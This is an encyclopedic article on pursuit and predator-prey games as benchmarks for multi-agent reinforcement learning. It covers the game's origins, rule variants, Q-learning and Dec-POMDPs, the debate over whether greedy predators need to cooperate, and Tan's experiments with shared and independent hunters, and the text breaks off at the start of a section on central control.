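# Pursuit and predator-prey games as benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning

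## What a pursuit game is and how agents learn to play it

In a pursuit game, a team of predators tries to catch one or more prey, usually on a grid. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the game in the mid-1980s to study how separate programs cooperate, and it later became a standard test for programs that learn to act together. Researchers also call it the pursuit domain or predator-prey. The predators are agents, meaning programs that receive information about their surroundings and choose actions.

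The classic version has four predators and one prey. *Talking Helps* (Jim and Giles, 2000) gives a complete set of rules for it. The board is a toroidal 30-by-30 grid, meaning that opposite edges join, so a piece that moves off the left side reappears on the right. The five pieces start on random squares. At each time step they all move at once, one square north, south, east or west, and the prey picks its direction at random. No two pieces may share a square, and if several try to enter the same one, all of them stay where they were. The predators win if they trap the prey by occupying the four squares next to it within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise they lose.

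Most of the difficulty is in the last few moves. If three predators are in place and the fourth is two steps from the open side, the prey has a one-in-four chance of escaping through the gap on the next step. If it does, the whole team has to surround it again on a different square, so a predator can do its own part perfectly and still receive no reward.

### Where the game came from

*On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala, 1986), a technical report for Boeing, introduced the pursuit game. Many papers date it to 1985. The report is not easy to find. In *Need help locating a paper*, Exelrud (2017) asked a mailing list of agent researchers for a copy, using the 1985 date.

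In the AI of the time, a "knowledge source" was a program module with expertise in one part of a problem. Benda and colleagues studied how much the relations between such modules matter. According to *Evolutionary learning of communicating agents* (Iba, 1998), they distinguished three relations. A communicating agent can request data from another, a negotiating agent can also bargain with the other over where each will move, and a controlling agent directs the other's moves. *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (Asher, Zaroukian and Barton, 2018) describes the experiments as comparing how efficiently predators caught the prey under different degrees of cooperation and control. The prey moved at random and the predators followed a fixed algorithm. Neither learned, and learning was introduced only in later work.

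Later writers disagree about what the original board looked like. Asher and colleagues draw it with walls on every side. Denzinger and Fuchs (1996), in *Experiments in Learning Prototypical Situations for Variants of the Pursuit Game*, put the basic game on an infinite grid. The survey by Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, illustrates it with a torus. The phrase "the original pursuit problem" therefore does not specify the rules, which matter a good deal.

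### Seven settings, and what happens when one changes

Stone and Veloso list seven things a designer has to choose: the definition of capture, the size and shape of the world, the predators' legal moves, whether the agents move at the same time or in turn, what the predators can see, whether and how they can communicate, and how the prey moves.

The number of predators needed depends mostly on the capture rule. On a torus, surrounding a prey takes four predators. On a walled board, three can pin it against an edge, or two in a corner. Another common rule counts the prey as caught when a predator lands on its square, so one predator can be enough. Denzinger and Fuchs call this "killing", as opposed to "capturing". In *Determining Improved Values for Coordination and Communication Parameters in Multiagent Systems*, Dowell and Stephens rank killing as the easiest goal, cornering as harder and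 surrounding as hardest, and they allow only surrounding. When the prey in their game wanders into a corner, the predators back away and wait for it to come out.

The size and shape of the board affect how hard the prey is to catch, even when the capture rule stays the same. On a 30-by-30 torus, no two squares are more than 30 steps apart, but if the board has walls, opposite corners are 58 steps apart. On an infinite plane, predators never catch a prey that moves as fast as they do and runs in a straight line with all of them behind it. On a torus, that prey wraps around and runs into them.

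The legal moves determine how many exits the prey has. Prey that moves only north, south, east and west has four. If it can also move diagonally, it has eight, which four predators cannot block. On a hexagonal board it has six. If only the predators can move diagonally, the chase gets shorter and capture is no harder. Jim and Giles forbid diagonal moves for this reason, and they also keep the predators from moving faster than the prey.

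The order of moves interacts with a rule that Stone and Veloso's list leaves out, the one for collisions. Dowell and Stephens settle a collision by lot: one of the pieces that wanted the square gets it and the others stay put. Jim and Giles block everybody. Take a prey with three predators holding their places around it and the fourth one step from the gap. The prey picks each of its four directions with equal probability. The chance that this attempt ends in capture, with no escape through the gap, then depends entirely on bookkeeping:

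| How a step works | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| Turns, predator moves first | 1 |
| Turns, prey moves first | 3/4 |
| All move at once, colliding pieces all stay put | 1, perhaps after several tries |
| All move at once, one colliding piece gets the square by lot | 7/8 |

In the third row, a collision only delays capture, because the prey is still in its pocket afterwards. In the fourth, the prey heads for the gap a quarter of the time and wins the draw in half of those cases. Differences of this size at every attempt add up over a long chase, so capture times from two papers are hard to compare unless both state the rule they used. Jim and Giles suspect that one earlier strategy, which succeeded in all 30 test cases when the pieces took turns, would have done much worse with simultaneous moves.

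The problem also depends on what the predators can see. In Jim and Giles's game, a predator senses the prey's rough distance and direction but not the other predators. Two positions can therefore look identical to a predator but require different moves, as when a teammate directly to its south blocks its way to the prey in one but not in the other. Jim and Giles call this the hidden state problem and report that it occurred very often in their simulations.

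Communication can partly make up for what each predator cannot see. Jim and Giles let four predators post short strings of 0s and 1s on a shared message board at each step, and every predator read the board before choosing its next move and message. One symbol per predator gives 16 possible boards, and two give 256. Teams with a message board outperformed silent ones, and longer strings helped further. Messages would be less useful if all the predators saw everything, but they could still convey an agent's intentions, which sensors cannot detect.

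Messages may also take time. Dowell and Stephens had three teams of four predators chase three prey and let the teams swap targets. Swapping cut the average chase from 43.7 moves to 35.3, or 19 per cent. But because the teams spent time sending and waiting for messages, simulated time fell by only 16 per cent, and the results varied more from run to run. Each message took only 3 per cent as long as a move, a ratio chosen to resemble ships hunting submarines. With slower messages, the advantage could well have vanished.

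The prey in the original game moved at random and sometimes stood still, which made it slower than the predators. After 100 steps, a random walker is typically only about 10 squares from where it began. Jim and Giles also test a "linear" prey, which picks one direction at the start and keeps to it. After 100 steps it has gone round the 30-square torus three times. A predator of equal speed can't catch it from behind, so one has to get in front and block it. This makes the linear prey much harder to catch than the random one, even though its behavior is, if anything, simpler. Prey that watch the predators and dodge them pose a different problem.

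Denzinger and Fuchs call the game the "blocks world" of their field, after the toy problem of stacking blocks that was used to test early planning programs. They add more settings: the hunters' speed, size, memory and number, and the starting position. The starting position is easy to overlook, but if every game begins from the same squares and nothing in it is random, a strategy that wins once will always win, and a learner can succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Current software packages make further design choices.

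### State, action, reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical scores for what happens. Its terms fit the pursuit game closely.

The state is the full description of the game at one moment, here the positions of all five pieces. A 30-by-30 board has about 580 trillion possible states. Because the board is a torus, only relative positions matter, which reduces the number to about 650 billion. Treating the four predators as interchangeable still leaves 27 billion. An observation is the part of the state that one agent sees. Jim and Giles sort the prey's distance into four bands and its direction into eight, so a silent predator can distinguish at most 32 situations. This makes learning fast but leaves out much of the state.

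Each predator has four moves, so the four predators have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible combinations of moves, called joint actions, at each step. Stone and Veloso point out that a single program could see the whole board and choose the joint action, treating the randomly moving prey as part of the surroundings. The game therefore doesn't require a separate decision-maker for each predator. Researchers usually use separate ones because each predator must act on its own observation, as separate robots would.

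A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A reward is a number that the game hands out after each step, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, from the starting position to capture or timeout. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ after the second, and so on. If the only reward is 1 for a capture and γ is 0.99, a capture at step 50 has a return of 0.61 and a capture at step 100 a return of 0.37. Without the discount the two would count the same, and the predators would have no reason to hurry. Some designers get the same effect by charging a small penalty for every step.

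### Learning by trial

Q-learning is the simplest method for finding a good policy in this setting, and many of the more elaborate ones build on it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. It then plays. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

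Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the return the agent now expects and the return it expected before. The learning rate α, such as 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new value.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero. When a predator steps into the last gap and the team receives a reward of 1, the estimate for that move in that situation rises to 0.1. After a second such capture it is 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19. If the predator then comes through the position one step before, its move there earns no reward but leads to a situation valued at 0.19, so the estimate for that move becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.017. Over many episodes, the value of a capture spreads back to earlier moves one step at a time. A table of estimates is impractical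 with billions of states, so most current work trains a neural network to supply the estimates.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better. The common remedy, called epsilon-greedy exploration, is to choose a random action with a small probability ε and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. This works well enough for a lone learner but less well for a team. With ε = 0.1, all four predators follow their best estimates in about 66 per cent of steps (0.9⁴). In the remaining third, at least one moves at random while the rest try to learn from the result. If a capture needs a particular move from each predator that none of them yet favours, each will make its move with probability 0.025, and all four will do so together about once in 2.6 million steps. Two predators would do so once in 1,600 steps.

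For a single learner, Q-learning's estimates of each action's value are guaranteed to approach the true values if the world's rules stay fixed, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The first condition fails for a predator whose three partners are also learning, because the same move in the same place can lead to a different reward once the partners change their habits. Much of the research on these games is about how to handle this problem.

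The formal model behind most of that research is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and joint action;
- one reward function, R(s, **a**), which depends on the state and the joint action **a** and pays every agent the same amount;
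- an observation rule, which gives the probability of what each agent sees;
- a discount factor γ.

The agents look for policies, one each, that together give the highest expected return. Because one observation may be ambiguous, a policy in this model can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. This helps the blocked predator in Jim and Giles's example. If it tried to go south and the prey's distance and direction have not changed, it has some evidence that a teammate is in the way, though the prey may instead have moved south at the same moment.

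No algorithm can find the best team policy for every Dec-POMDP in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even with two agents and a limited number of steps. Researchers therefore settle for methods that do well on particular games. A Dec-POMDP can include a prey that moves by a set rule, because the prey's movement is then part of the transition rule. It does not cover games in which the prey also learns or each predator gets its own reward.

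### Two older subjects with similar names

Ecologists had predator-prey models long before Boeing did. Those models, which go back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s, describe the sizes of populations. In the simplest one the number of prey x and the number of predators y change over time according to

dx/dt = ax − bxy  and  dy/dt = cxy − dy

so that prey multiply when left alone, predators starve when prey are scarce, and the two numbers rise and fall in cycles. No individual animal appears in the equations, and neither does a chase.

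The mathematical theory of pursuit and evasion is closer to the pursuit game and easier to confuse with it. It concerns when pursuers can guarantee a capture against an evader that plays as well as possible. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs developed one branch, differential games, in which positions change continuously and both sides steer. In his best-known example, a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slow pedestrian who can turn on the spot, and the problem is to find the speeds and turning circles for which the driver can always force a hit. An older puzzle, which Richard Rado posed in the 1930s, puts a lion and a man of equal speed in a circular arena. Abram Besicovitch overturned the long-held belief that the lion would win by finding a path along which the man escapes for ever, although the lion can get as close as it likes.

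On graphs the corresponding game is cops and robbers. The two sides take turns moving along the edges, both can see the whole graph and every player's position, and the cops win when one of them lands on the robber. On a ring of four or more points, it takes two cops to guarantee a catch, because a competent robber can keep moving away from a single cop. On a toroidal grid such as the 30-by-30 board, it takes three cops.

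Answers of this kind are theorems that hold for every evader, whereas a result from a pursuit game is an average over trials against a particular programmed prey. Predators that catch the random prey in every trial may fail against the linear one. The theorem about three cops also doesn't establish whether three learners, each with a partial view of the board, would find the winning strategy by trial and error.

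## Does catching the prey need cooperation?

To catch the prey, four predators must end up on four different squares. In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether this requires cooperation. Some gave the predators leaders, messages or ways of reasoning about each other. Richard Korf argued that none of this was needed, because predators that each follow a simple selfish rule catch the prey anyway. If he was right, the game is a poor test of cooperation.

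### Heading for the nearest square

Stephens and Merx (1990), in *The Effect of Agent Control Strategy on the Performance of a DAI Pursuit Problem*, tried a simple "local" strategy. As Stone and Veloso describe it, each predator moves toward the nearest of the four squares beside the prey. The predators can't see each other, so two of them may head for the same square.

Here is how that goes wrong. P is the prey, A to D are the predators, and o is the one open square beside the prey:

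```
.  .  C  .  .
A  B  P  D  .
.  .  o  .  .
```

A's closest target is the square where B is standing, one step away. The open square is three steps away, and the first of those steps would take A further from B's square. So A keeps trying to move into B's square, while B stays there because it has already reached its target. This continues for as long as the prey stays where it is.

Such jams are common. If the prey never moves and each predator picks one of the four squares at random and sticks to it, all four pick different squares in 4!/4⁴ = 24/256 of cases, or about 9 per cent. A wandering prey makes jams easier to escape, because each move changes which square is closest to each predator and can free the predators.

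Stephens and Merx compared the local strategy, which did poorly, with "distributed" and "central" ones. In Dowell and Stephens's example of central control, two diagonal lines through the prey divide the board into four quadrants, and a controlling agent sends one predator into each. Once all four are in place, an arrangement called a Lieb configuration, they close in together. Each has its own side of the prey, so no two compete for a square.

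### Korf's rule

Korf (1992), in *A Simple Solution to Pursuit Games*, did without a leader. The prey attracts each predator, and the nearest other predator repels it. On its turn a predator scores every square it could move to, and its own, and takes the one with the lowest score:

score = (distance to the prey) − k × (distance to the nearest other predator)

The constant k sets the strength of the repulsion. The notation follows *Cooperation Strategies for Pursuit Games*, by Reverte, Gallego and colleagues, which gives a modified version of the rule with k between 0 and 1.

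The rule did especially well in a version of the game where pieces can also move diagonally. Distance there is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which is also the number of steps the trip takes. Put the prey at (0, 0), predator A at (−4, 0) and predator B at (−4, 2), with the rest of the team on the far side of the prey. Let k be 0.4. These are A's three squares nearest the prey, and the square it is on:

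| Square | Distance to prey | Distance to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| (−3, −1) | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| (−4, 0), staying put | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

The other five squares all score worse than 1.8, so A moves to (−3, −1). B goes next and, by the same calculation, moves to (−3, 3). Both are now one step nearer the prey, and the gap between them has grown from two squares to four. Attraction alone would have left A with three equally good squares. As long as k is below one half, repulsion only breaks such ties and never makes a predator pass up a free square that is nearer the prey, but this is enough to spread the team around the prey.

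In Korf's version of the game, the prey moved first and the predators followed one at a time. Eight predators hunted on the diagonal board, where the prey has eight adjacent squares it can escape to. The prey moved to the square furthest from its nearest predator, which Korf considered much harder to handle than random movement. According to Haynes and Sen (1996), in *Learning Cases to Resolve Conflicts and Improve Group Behavior*, the predators caught it from all 1,000 random starting positions. The predators' rule also did well on a hexagonal board.

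Predators using max-norm distance did badly on the ordinary board, where pieces move only north, south, east and west. Haynes and Sen write that these predators circle the prey and let it escape. With the prey at (0, 0), the squares (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both at distance 1, but only a predator on (1, 0) blocks an exit. Korf regarded the four-direction game as a poor approximation of continuous space, where a pursuer can approach from any angle.

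### What Korf concluded

Korf's argument has four steps:

1. Each predator minimises its own score. It sends no messages and has no leader or plan.
2. Predators like this catch the prey every time.
3. So catching the prey doesn't require explicit cooperation.
4. The pursuit game resembles many other tasks that groups perform, so explicit cooperation is rarely needed in those either.

Much of the coordination in nature and in machines, Korf wrote, can be seen as "an emergent property of the interaction of greedy agents".

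Korf's predators are selfish in an odd sense, though, because they see each other and their rule includes a repulsion term designed to spread the team out. Without that term, the rule is close to the local strategy of Stephens and Merx. The experiment therefore shows that predators can do without messages if they all see each other and follow a rule written with the team in mind. This finding is useful, but weaker than the claim that greedy agents are enough.

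The second step depends on the rules of the game. Because Korf's predators moved in turn, each could see where the previous one had gone, and two never tried to enter the same square at once. Diagonal moves also helped. In the jam drawn above, a predator stuck behind a teammate on the diagonal board has two other squares equally close to the prey, and both count towards surrounding it.

The last step of the argument, which generalizes from one toy problem to cooperation in general, is the weakest. Stone and Veloso point out that if local greedy rules solved the game, there would be no reason to keep studying it. They add that Haynes and Sen found versions of the game in which those rules fail.

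### The prey that runs in a straight line

In *Evolving Multiagent Coordination Strategies with Genetic Programming*, Haynes, Sen and colleagues (1995) bred predator programs by keeping the best of a population and recombining their parts. The evolved predators beat all but one of the hand-written strategies in the literature. The researchers then let the prey evolve as well, expecting an arms race, but *Evolving Behavioral Strategies in Predators and Prey* (Haynes and Sen, 1996) reports that it never started. Instead, a simple prey evolved that ran in a straight line, like the linear prey that Jim and Giles later used, and consistently escaped all the predator strategies.

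Getting in front of the prey is the hard part. Suppose the prey runs east at one square per step, and a predator is *a* columns ahead of it and *b* rows to the side. If the predator heads straight for the prey's row, it arrives after *b* steps. By then the prey has come *b* columns closer, so the predator gets in front only if *a* is greater than *b*. Each step the predator takes west, towards the prey, shortens its lead by another two columns.

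A greedy predator that minimises Manhattan distance (columns plus rows) can't tell these two kinds of step apart, because a step west and a step towards the row each reduce the distance by one. If it breaks ties at random, it takes about equal numbers of each, so it needs *a* to be more than about 3*b*. From three rows away, it needs a lead of ten columns, when four would have been enough.

Greedy predators behind the prey make a worse mistake by chasing it. On a torus 30 squares around, a predator ten columns behind the prey is also twenty columns ahead of it, so it could step into the prey's row and wait. A greedy predator chases because that route is shorter.

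The condition that *a* is greater than *b* describes the quadrant in front of the prey in a Lieb configuration. A team with one predator in each quadrant can therefore cut the prey off whichever way it runs. The predators would not form this arrangement if each only minimised its own distance to the prey.

In the 1995 experiments, predators that minimised Manhattan distance caught the straight-running prey in 22 per cent of trials. Predators that measured distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, as Korf's did, never caught it.

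A prey that never turns stops when a predator blocks its path, but the other three predators must still fill the remaining squares around it without getting in each other's way. Haynes and Sen therefore also tested the predators on a prey that never moves. They used a 30-by-30 torus on which all agents moved at the same time and could not move diagonally. The prey started in the centre and the predators at random positions. Every predator could see all the others, but they could not communicate. The running prey paused 10 per cent of the time, so the predators were slightly faster. If two agents tried to enter the same square, one of them bounced back to where it had been.

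The basic predators minimised Manhattan distance to the prey. A second group also broke ties by looking two moves ahead and then preferring the square that the fewest teammates might choose. A third group learned exceptions. Whenever a move failed, the predator recorded which agents were in the nearby squares from which a clash could come and whether the prey was ahead, to the left or to the right. The next time it met that situation, it skipped the move and tried its next best. These predators trained on 100 chases before the test.

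| Predators | Still prey, catches in 100 | Straight-running prey, catches in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic greedy rule | 3 | 2 |
| With tie-breaking rules | 46 | 20 |
| With exceptions learned on the still prey | 97 | 54 |
| With exceptions learned on the running prey | not tested | 66 |

The most striking figure here is the basic rule's score of 3 against a target that doesn't move. Captures took between 19 and 28 steps on average, which fits the idea that the predators either finish quickly or get stuck for good. The 2 per cent against the running prey is far below the earlier 22 per cent for nominally the same rule, presumably because the set-up had changed.

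This is an incomplete reply to Korf, because the basic rule lacks the repulsion in Korf's full rule and the board is the one Korf had set aside as unrealistic. The results do refute the broad claim that greedy behavior is enough. They don't show that predators need to communicate, since the successful ones never exchanged messages. Each learned which squares its teammates were likely to take and stopped competing for them.

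### Predators that reason about each other

Levy and Rosenschein (1992), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Distributed Artificial Intelligence and the Pursuit Problem*, also began with selfish predators, but theirs anticipate what the others will do. Each predator tries to maximise its own payoff, and Levy and Rosenschein chose a payoff function that leads selfish agents to cooperate. The predators look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which none could do better by changing only its own choice. According to Stone and Veloso, this requires every predator to know where all the others are.

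The jam described earlier shows how such reasoning can help. Suppose the prey is standing still and A and B both get a higher payoff the sooner the team captures it. If A walks round to the open square, the capture takes three steps. If B moves to the open square and A takes B's place, it takes two. The faster solution requires B to leave a place it has already reached, which a predator minimising its own distance to the prey would never do.

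Both solutions are equilibria. If A and B expect different ones, they may both head for the open square and leave the western one empty. To avoid this, they need a shared convention, such as "choose the faster capture", which a designer must supply or the predators must learn. Vidal and Durfee (1995) handled a similar problem by having each predator predict the others' moves, taking into account their predictions of its own. They limited the depth of these nested predictions because the reasoning would otherwise never end.

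### Which rules make coordination necessary

Denzinger and Fuchs changed several rules of the game while keeping the learning method the same. All hunters on a team shared a list of up to 30 example situations, each paired with a move, and each hunter made the move for the example most like its current situation. A genetic algorithm evolved the list. Their results, along with those of the Tulsa group and of Reverte and colleagues, suggest that four features of the rules matter most.

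When a hunter only has to land on the prey's square, coordination hardly matters. On a walled 30-by-30 board, hunters that could see the prey but not each other caught it within 200 steps from at least 96 per cent of random starts, whatever the prey's strategy. One hunter was enough for a randomly moving prey, and two were enough for the others. Letting the hunters see each other sometimes lowered the success rate, from 99 to 74 per cent against one evasive prey, because the learning method had more information to handle.

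**How the prey moves.** Cornering the prey is harder. Denzinger and Fuchs had two hunters do it on the same walled board, without diagonal moves and from random starts. The table gives the share of hunts that succeeded within 200 steps:

| Prey's strategy | Hunters see only the prey | Hunters also see each other |
|---|---|---|
| Get away from the nearest hunter | 100% | 83% |
| Move at random | 10% | 50% |
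| Maximise the total distance from all hunters | 0% | 11% |
| Get away from the nearest hunter, then from the next nearest | 0% | 99% |

More time helped only against the random prey, which eventually wandered into a position where it could be caught. Against the other prey, nearly all failures were deadlocks. Adding a third predator also helped. Three predators that ignored each other caught the two hardest prey in the table about 100 per cent of the time, so extra predators can make up for a lack of coordination.

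Running away took most of these prey to the edge of the board, where two hunters could trap them. Denzinger and Fuchs also designed a prey that avoids the walls. Catching it takes four hunters, and they succeeded only if they could see each other. On an unbounded grid with a random prey, four hunters that could see each other had a 55 per cent success rate, and only when they had 10,000 steps.

The predators need to spread out before the chase begins if the prey is as fast as they are. If it is slower, they can catch up by chasing it. For example, a predator directly behind a prey that pauses 10 per cent of the time gains about one square every ten steps. Either way, the predators have to divide the four squares around the prey among themselves.

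Turn-taking removes much of the need to coordinate, since each predator can react to the others' moves. Reverte and colleagues tested four predators using Korf's rule on a torus where everyone moved at once and diagonal moves were legal. Predators that collided reappeared in random places. Capture took 366 steps on average. They quote 119 steps for Korf's own game, though Haynes and Sen state that Korf gave no average.

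Part of the problem was that a predator moving away from its nearest teammate could run into another one. When Reverte and colleagues made each predator keep its distance from all the others, the average number of steps fell from about 490 to 50 for predators that could see the whole board, and from about 3,000 to 1,050 for predators that could see only three squares in each direction.

In both versions, the predators still follow greedy rules and send no messages. Reverte and colleagues then let nearby predators tell each other where the prey was and which moves they were considering, and trained a neural network to choose moves from that information. These predators collided far less and caught the prey in 25 to 35 per cent fewer steps than predators that shared only the prey's location.

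## Learning separately, sharing information, or learning as one team

There are three main ways to organise a team of predators that learn to hunt instead of following a hand-written rule. A central controller receives everything the predators observe and chooses all their moves. Independent learners each learn from their own observations and rewards, and treat their teammates as part of the environment. In the third approach, the predators learn separately but share what they see, what they have learned, or other messages.

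A big advantage of a central controller is that its environment doesn't change if the prey follows a fixed rule, so Q-learning is still guaranteed to find the true values. The disadvantage is the number of joint actions. Four predators have 256 joint actions if each can only move in four directions, and 5⁴ = 625 if each can also stay put. A controller that stores its estimates in a table then needs 625 of them for every state, while four independent learners need five each, or 20 in all. With eight predators, the controller needs 390,625 estimates per state and the independent learners need 40. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the example of seven agents with six actions each, which need 42 estimates per state if they learn separately and 6⁷, or 279,936, if they learn values for joint actions.

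A larger table of joint actions takes more storage, but the bigger problem is that it takes more experience to fill, because the controller has to try a joint action to learn its value. The controller must also collect every agent's observations and send every agent its action at each step, which real robots may be unable to do. Much current work therefore uses centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses information about all the agents but each agent's policy needs only that agent's own observations.

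### Partners that keep changing

Independent learners avoid the long table but lose Q-learning's guarantee, because their partners are learning too. For predator *i*, the chance of reaching state s′ from state s by action aᵢ is

P(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the partners' actions, π is the probability that the partners choose that combination, and T is the game's transition rule. T is fixed, but π shifts whenever a partner learns something, so P shifts too. The predator can't tell whether the game is random, a partner has changed its habits, or a partner has just made an exploratory move.

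Suppose a capture gives a reward of 1 and requires two predators beside the prey. Predator A is learning the value of moving next to the prey, and predator B joins it 80 per cent of the time, so A's estimate settles around 0.8. Then B starts joining only 20 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, A needs about 17 more visits to the same situation before its estimate falls to 0.3. Meanwhile B is adjusting to A, so B's policy may have changed again by then.

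Exploration makes this worse. Matignon and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which one agent makes a random move, the others adapt as though it were a lasting change, and their adaptation disrupts the first agent's learning. In their pursuit experiments, they kept the chance of at least one agent exploring to 10 per cent per step, which for a team of four means that each predator explores on only about 2.6 per cent of steps.

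They also compared ordinary Q-learning with three variants meant to cope with changing partners:

- Distributed Q-learning raises an estimate after good results and never lowers it, on the theory that every bad result is a partner's mistake.
- Hysteretic Q-learning uses a high learning rate for good surprises and a low one for bad surprises.
- WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast" policy hill climbing, changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than its past average and quickly when it is doing worse.

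In the example of A and B, a hysteretic learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 would settle at about 0.98 while B is reliable and at 0.71 afterwards. It would probably keep stepping up to the prey, which gives B a chance to relearn its part. It would also badly overrate a move that fails because of bad luck.

Two versions of the pursuit game put these methods to work. In one, two predators hunted on a 10-by-10 torus where a fifth of their moves came out random. To make a capture, one predator had to step onto the prey while the other stood beside it, and both paid a heavy penalty if one tried alone or they collided. In the other, four predators had to surround a prey on a 7-by-7 torus, and each saw only the rough direction of the others and whether they were near or far. Here are the results after 10,000 training trials of 1,000 steps each, averaged over five runs:

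| Method | Two predators, captures per 1,000 steps | Two predators, penalties over the last 1,000 test trials | Four predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Lowest of the four, unstable | 2,325 | No captures for over 5,000 trials, then a quick but unstable rise |
| Distributed | About 25 | 6,109 | Did not learn to coordinate |
| Hysteretic | About 40 | 3,333 | First captures as late as ordinary Q-learning, then a slow rise |
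| WoLF-PHC | About 40 | 3,738 | About 100 per 1,000 steps in three runs, none in two |

Distributed Q-learning ignores bad results, which works badly in a random environment because a lucky capture looks like a reliable one. With two predators, it received roughly one penalty for every four captures, and each penalty was five times the size of the capture reward. Ordinary Q-learning does not account for partners whose behaviour changes, so it has no guarantee of success, but its four predators eventually learned to capture the prey. The ranking of methods for four predators is uncertain because each method had only five runs, and two of WoLF-PHC's ended at zero.

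### Tan's hunters

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) is the classic comparison of separate and cooperating learners. It tested whether cooperating learners did better than the same number of learners that didn't cooperate, and what drawbacks cooperation had. Hunters chased randomly moving prey on a walled 10-by-10 grid. Both moved one square up, down, left or right, and several agents could share a square. Hunters that took part in a capture earned a reward, and hunters received a small penalty for every move without a capture. Each hunter had its own Q-learning table. During training, it was more likely to choose moves with higher estimated values, and in the tests it always chose the move with the highest value.

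Each hunter saw only a square window around itself. It recorded the nearest prey's position relative to its own, or that no prey was in sight. A window that reaches two squares in every direction covers 25 squares, which gives 26 situations. With four moves, a table with one entry for each situation and move has 104 entries.

Tan first tested shared sight by giving a lone hunter a scout that moved at random, could not catch prey, and reported its moves and what it saw. If the scout was three squares east of the hunter and saw prey two squares north of itself, the hunter could work out that the prey was three squares east and two north. The hunter used the scout's sight only when it saw no prey itself. With a scout, it caught prey in fewer steps, and the improvement grew with the scout's range of sight.

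Then two hunters scouted for each other, and either could catch the prey alone. With the longest sight range, they did better than two independent hunters in both training and testing. With a medium range, they did better only in testing. With the shortest range, sharing what they saw made them slower in training and no better in testing.

According to Tan, a short-sighted hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. For example, a hunter might set off after a prey reported five squares away, only for its partner to lose sight of the prey two steps later. The hunter then sees nothing again, so its estimate for "prey five squares away" rests on the value of seeing nothing, and it learns little about how to finish the chase. Sharing reports also enlarges the hunter's table. On a 10-by-10 board, a prey can be up to nine squares away in each direction, which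 makes 361 relative positions. A hunter that can see two squares has 26 situations to learn without reports and may have 362 with them, many of which do not lead to a capture.

The next experiments were about sharing what the hunters had learned. Either hunter could still catch the prey alone. Tan tried four arrangements:

- Both hunters used and updated one table.
- They kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
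- After a capture, the successful hunter sent the other the whole sequence of what it had seen, done and earned, and the other replayed the sequence to update its own table.
- Both learned from the recorded hunts of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

All four methods sped up learning, but none changed the final level of performance. The expert's hunts helped most, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that any one of the other three was best. This makes sense if sharing mainly gives each hunter more experience. When two hunters update one table, every situation gets about twice as many updates, but the best table for a hunter that sees only the prey stays the same. Two hunters can share a table only if they see the world in the same way, whereas a recorded hunt is useful to any hunter that can interpret it, even one with a different range of sight. In deep learning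 today, the usual counterpart of a shared table is parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one neural network.

### Why hunters that ignore each other fail at joint capture

In Tan's last set of experiments, a capture needed two hunters, each on the prey's square or next to it. With two prey on the board, independent hunters each learned to approach the nearest prey. They were rewarded if they chose the same one, but kept receiving a penalty for each step when they chose different prey. Their performance went up and down without improving much.

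A hunter that sees only the prey faces the hidden state problem that Jim and Giles described. Its table has a single entry for "prey one square to the east", whether its partner is two squares away or on the far side of the board. If the partner is near, the hunter should close in. If the partner is far away, it would often do better to leave that prey and join its partner. The value stored for each move is an average over both cases, so the hunter must choose the same move in both. More training makes the average more accurate but can't separate the two cases.

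Tan then let each hunter see its partner when the partner was within its window. This raised the number of situations for a hunter with a two-square window from 26 to 26 × 26 = 676, and with three partners represented the same way it would be 456,976. Each table entry gets far fewer visits at first, so the hunters that saw each other started behind the independent ones. They later overtook them because they could learn one move for when the partner was near and another for when it was far away. Hunters that also exchanged reports of what they saw had an even larger table and a slower start, but ended up fastest of all.

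Independent hunters took more steps than cooperating hunters even when there was only one prey, which both could simply walk up to. Tan suggests that hunters that know where their partner is learn better ways of approaching, such as herding the prey, but found these patterns hard to analyse and inferred them from the difference in speed. The plotted learning curves for joint capture are typical runs, not averages.

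In all of these experiments, each hunter chose its own moves and learned from its own rewards, even when the hunters cooperated. Tan varied what the hunters knew but never used one program to control both.

### One controller against three networks

Chern Han Yong and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin tested central control directly. Like Haynes and Sen, they used evolution instead of Q-learning, but they evolved populations of neural networks.

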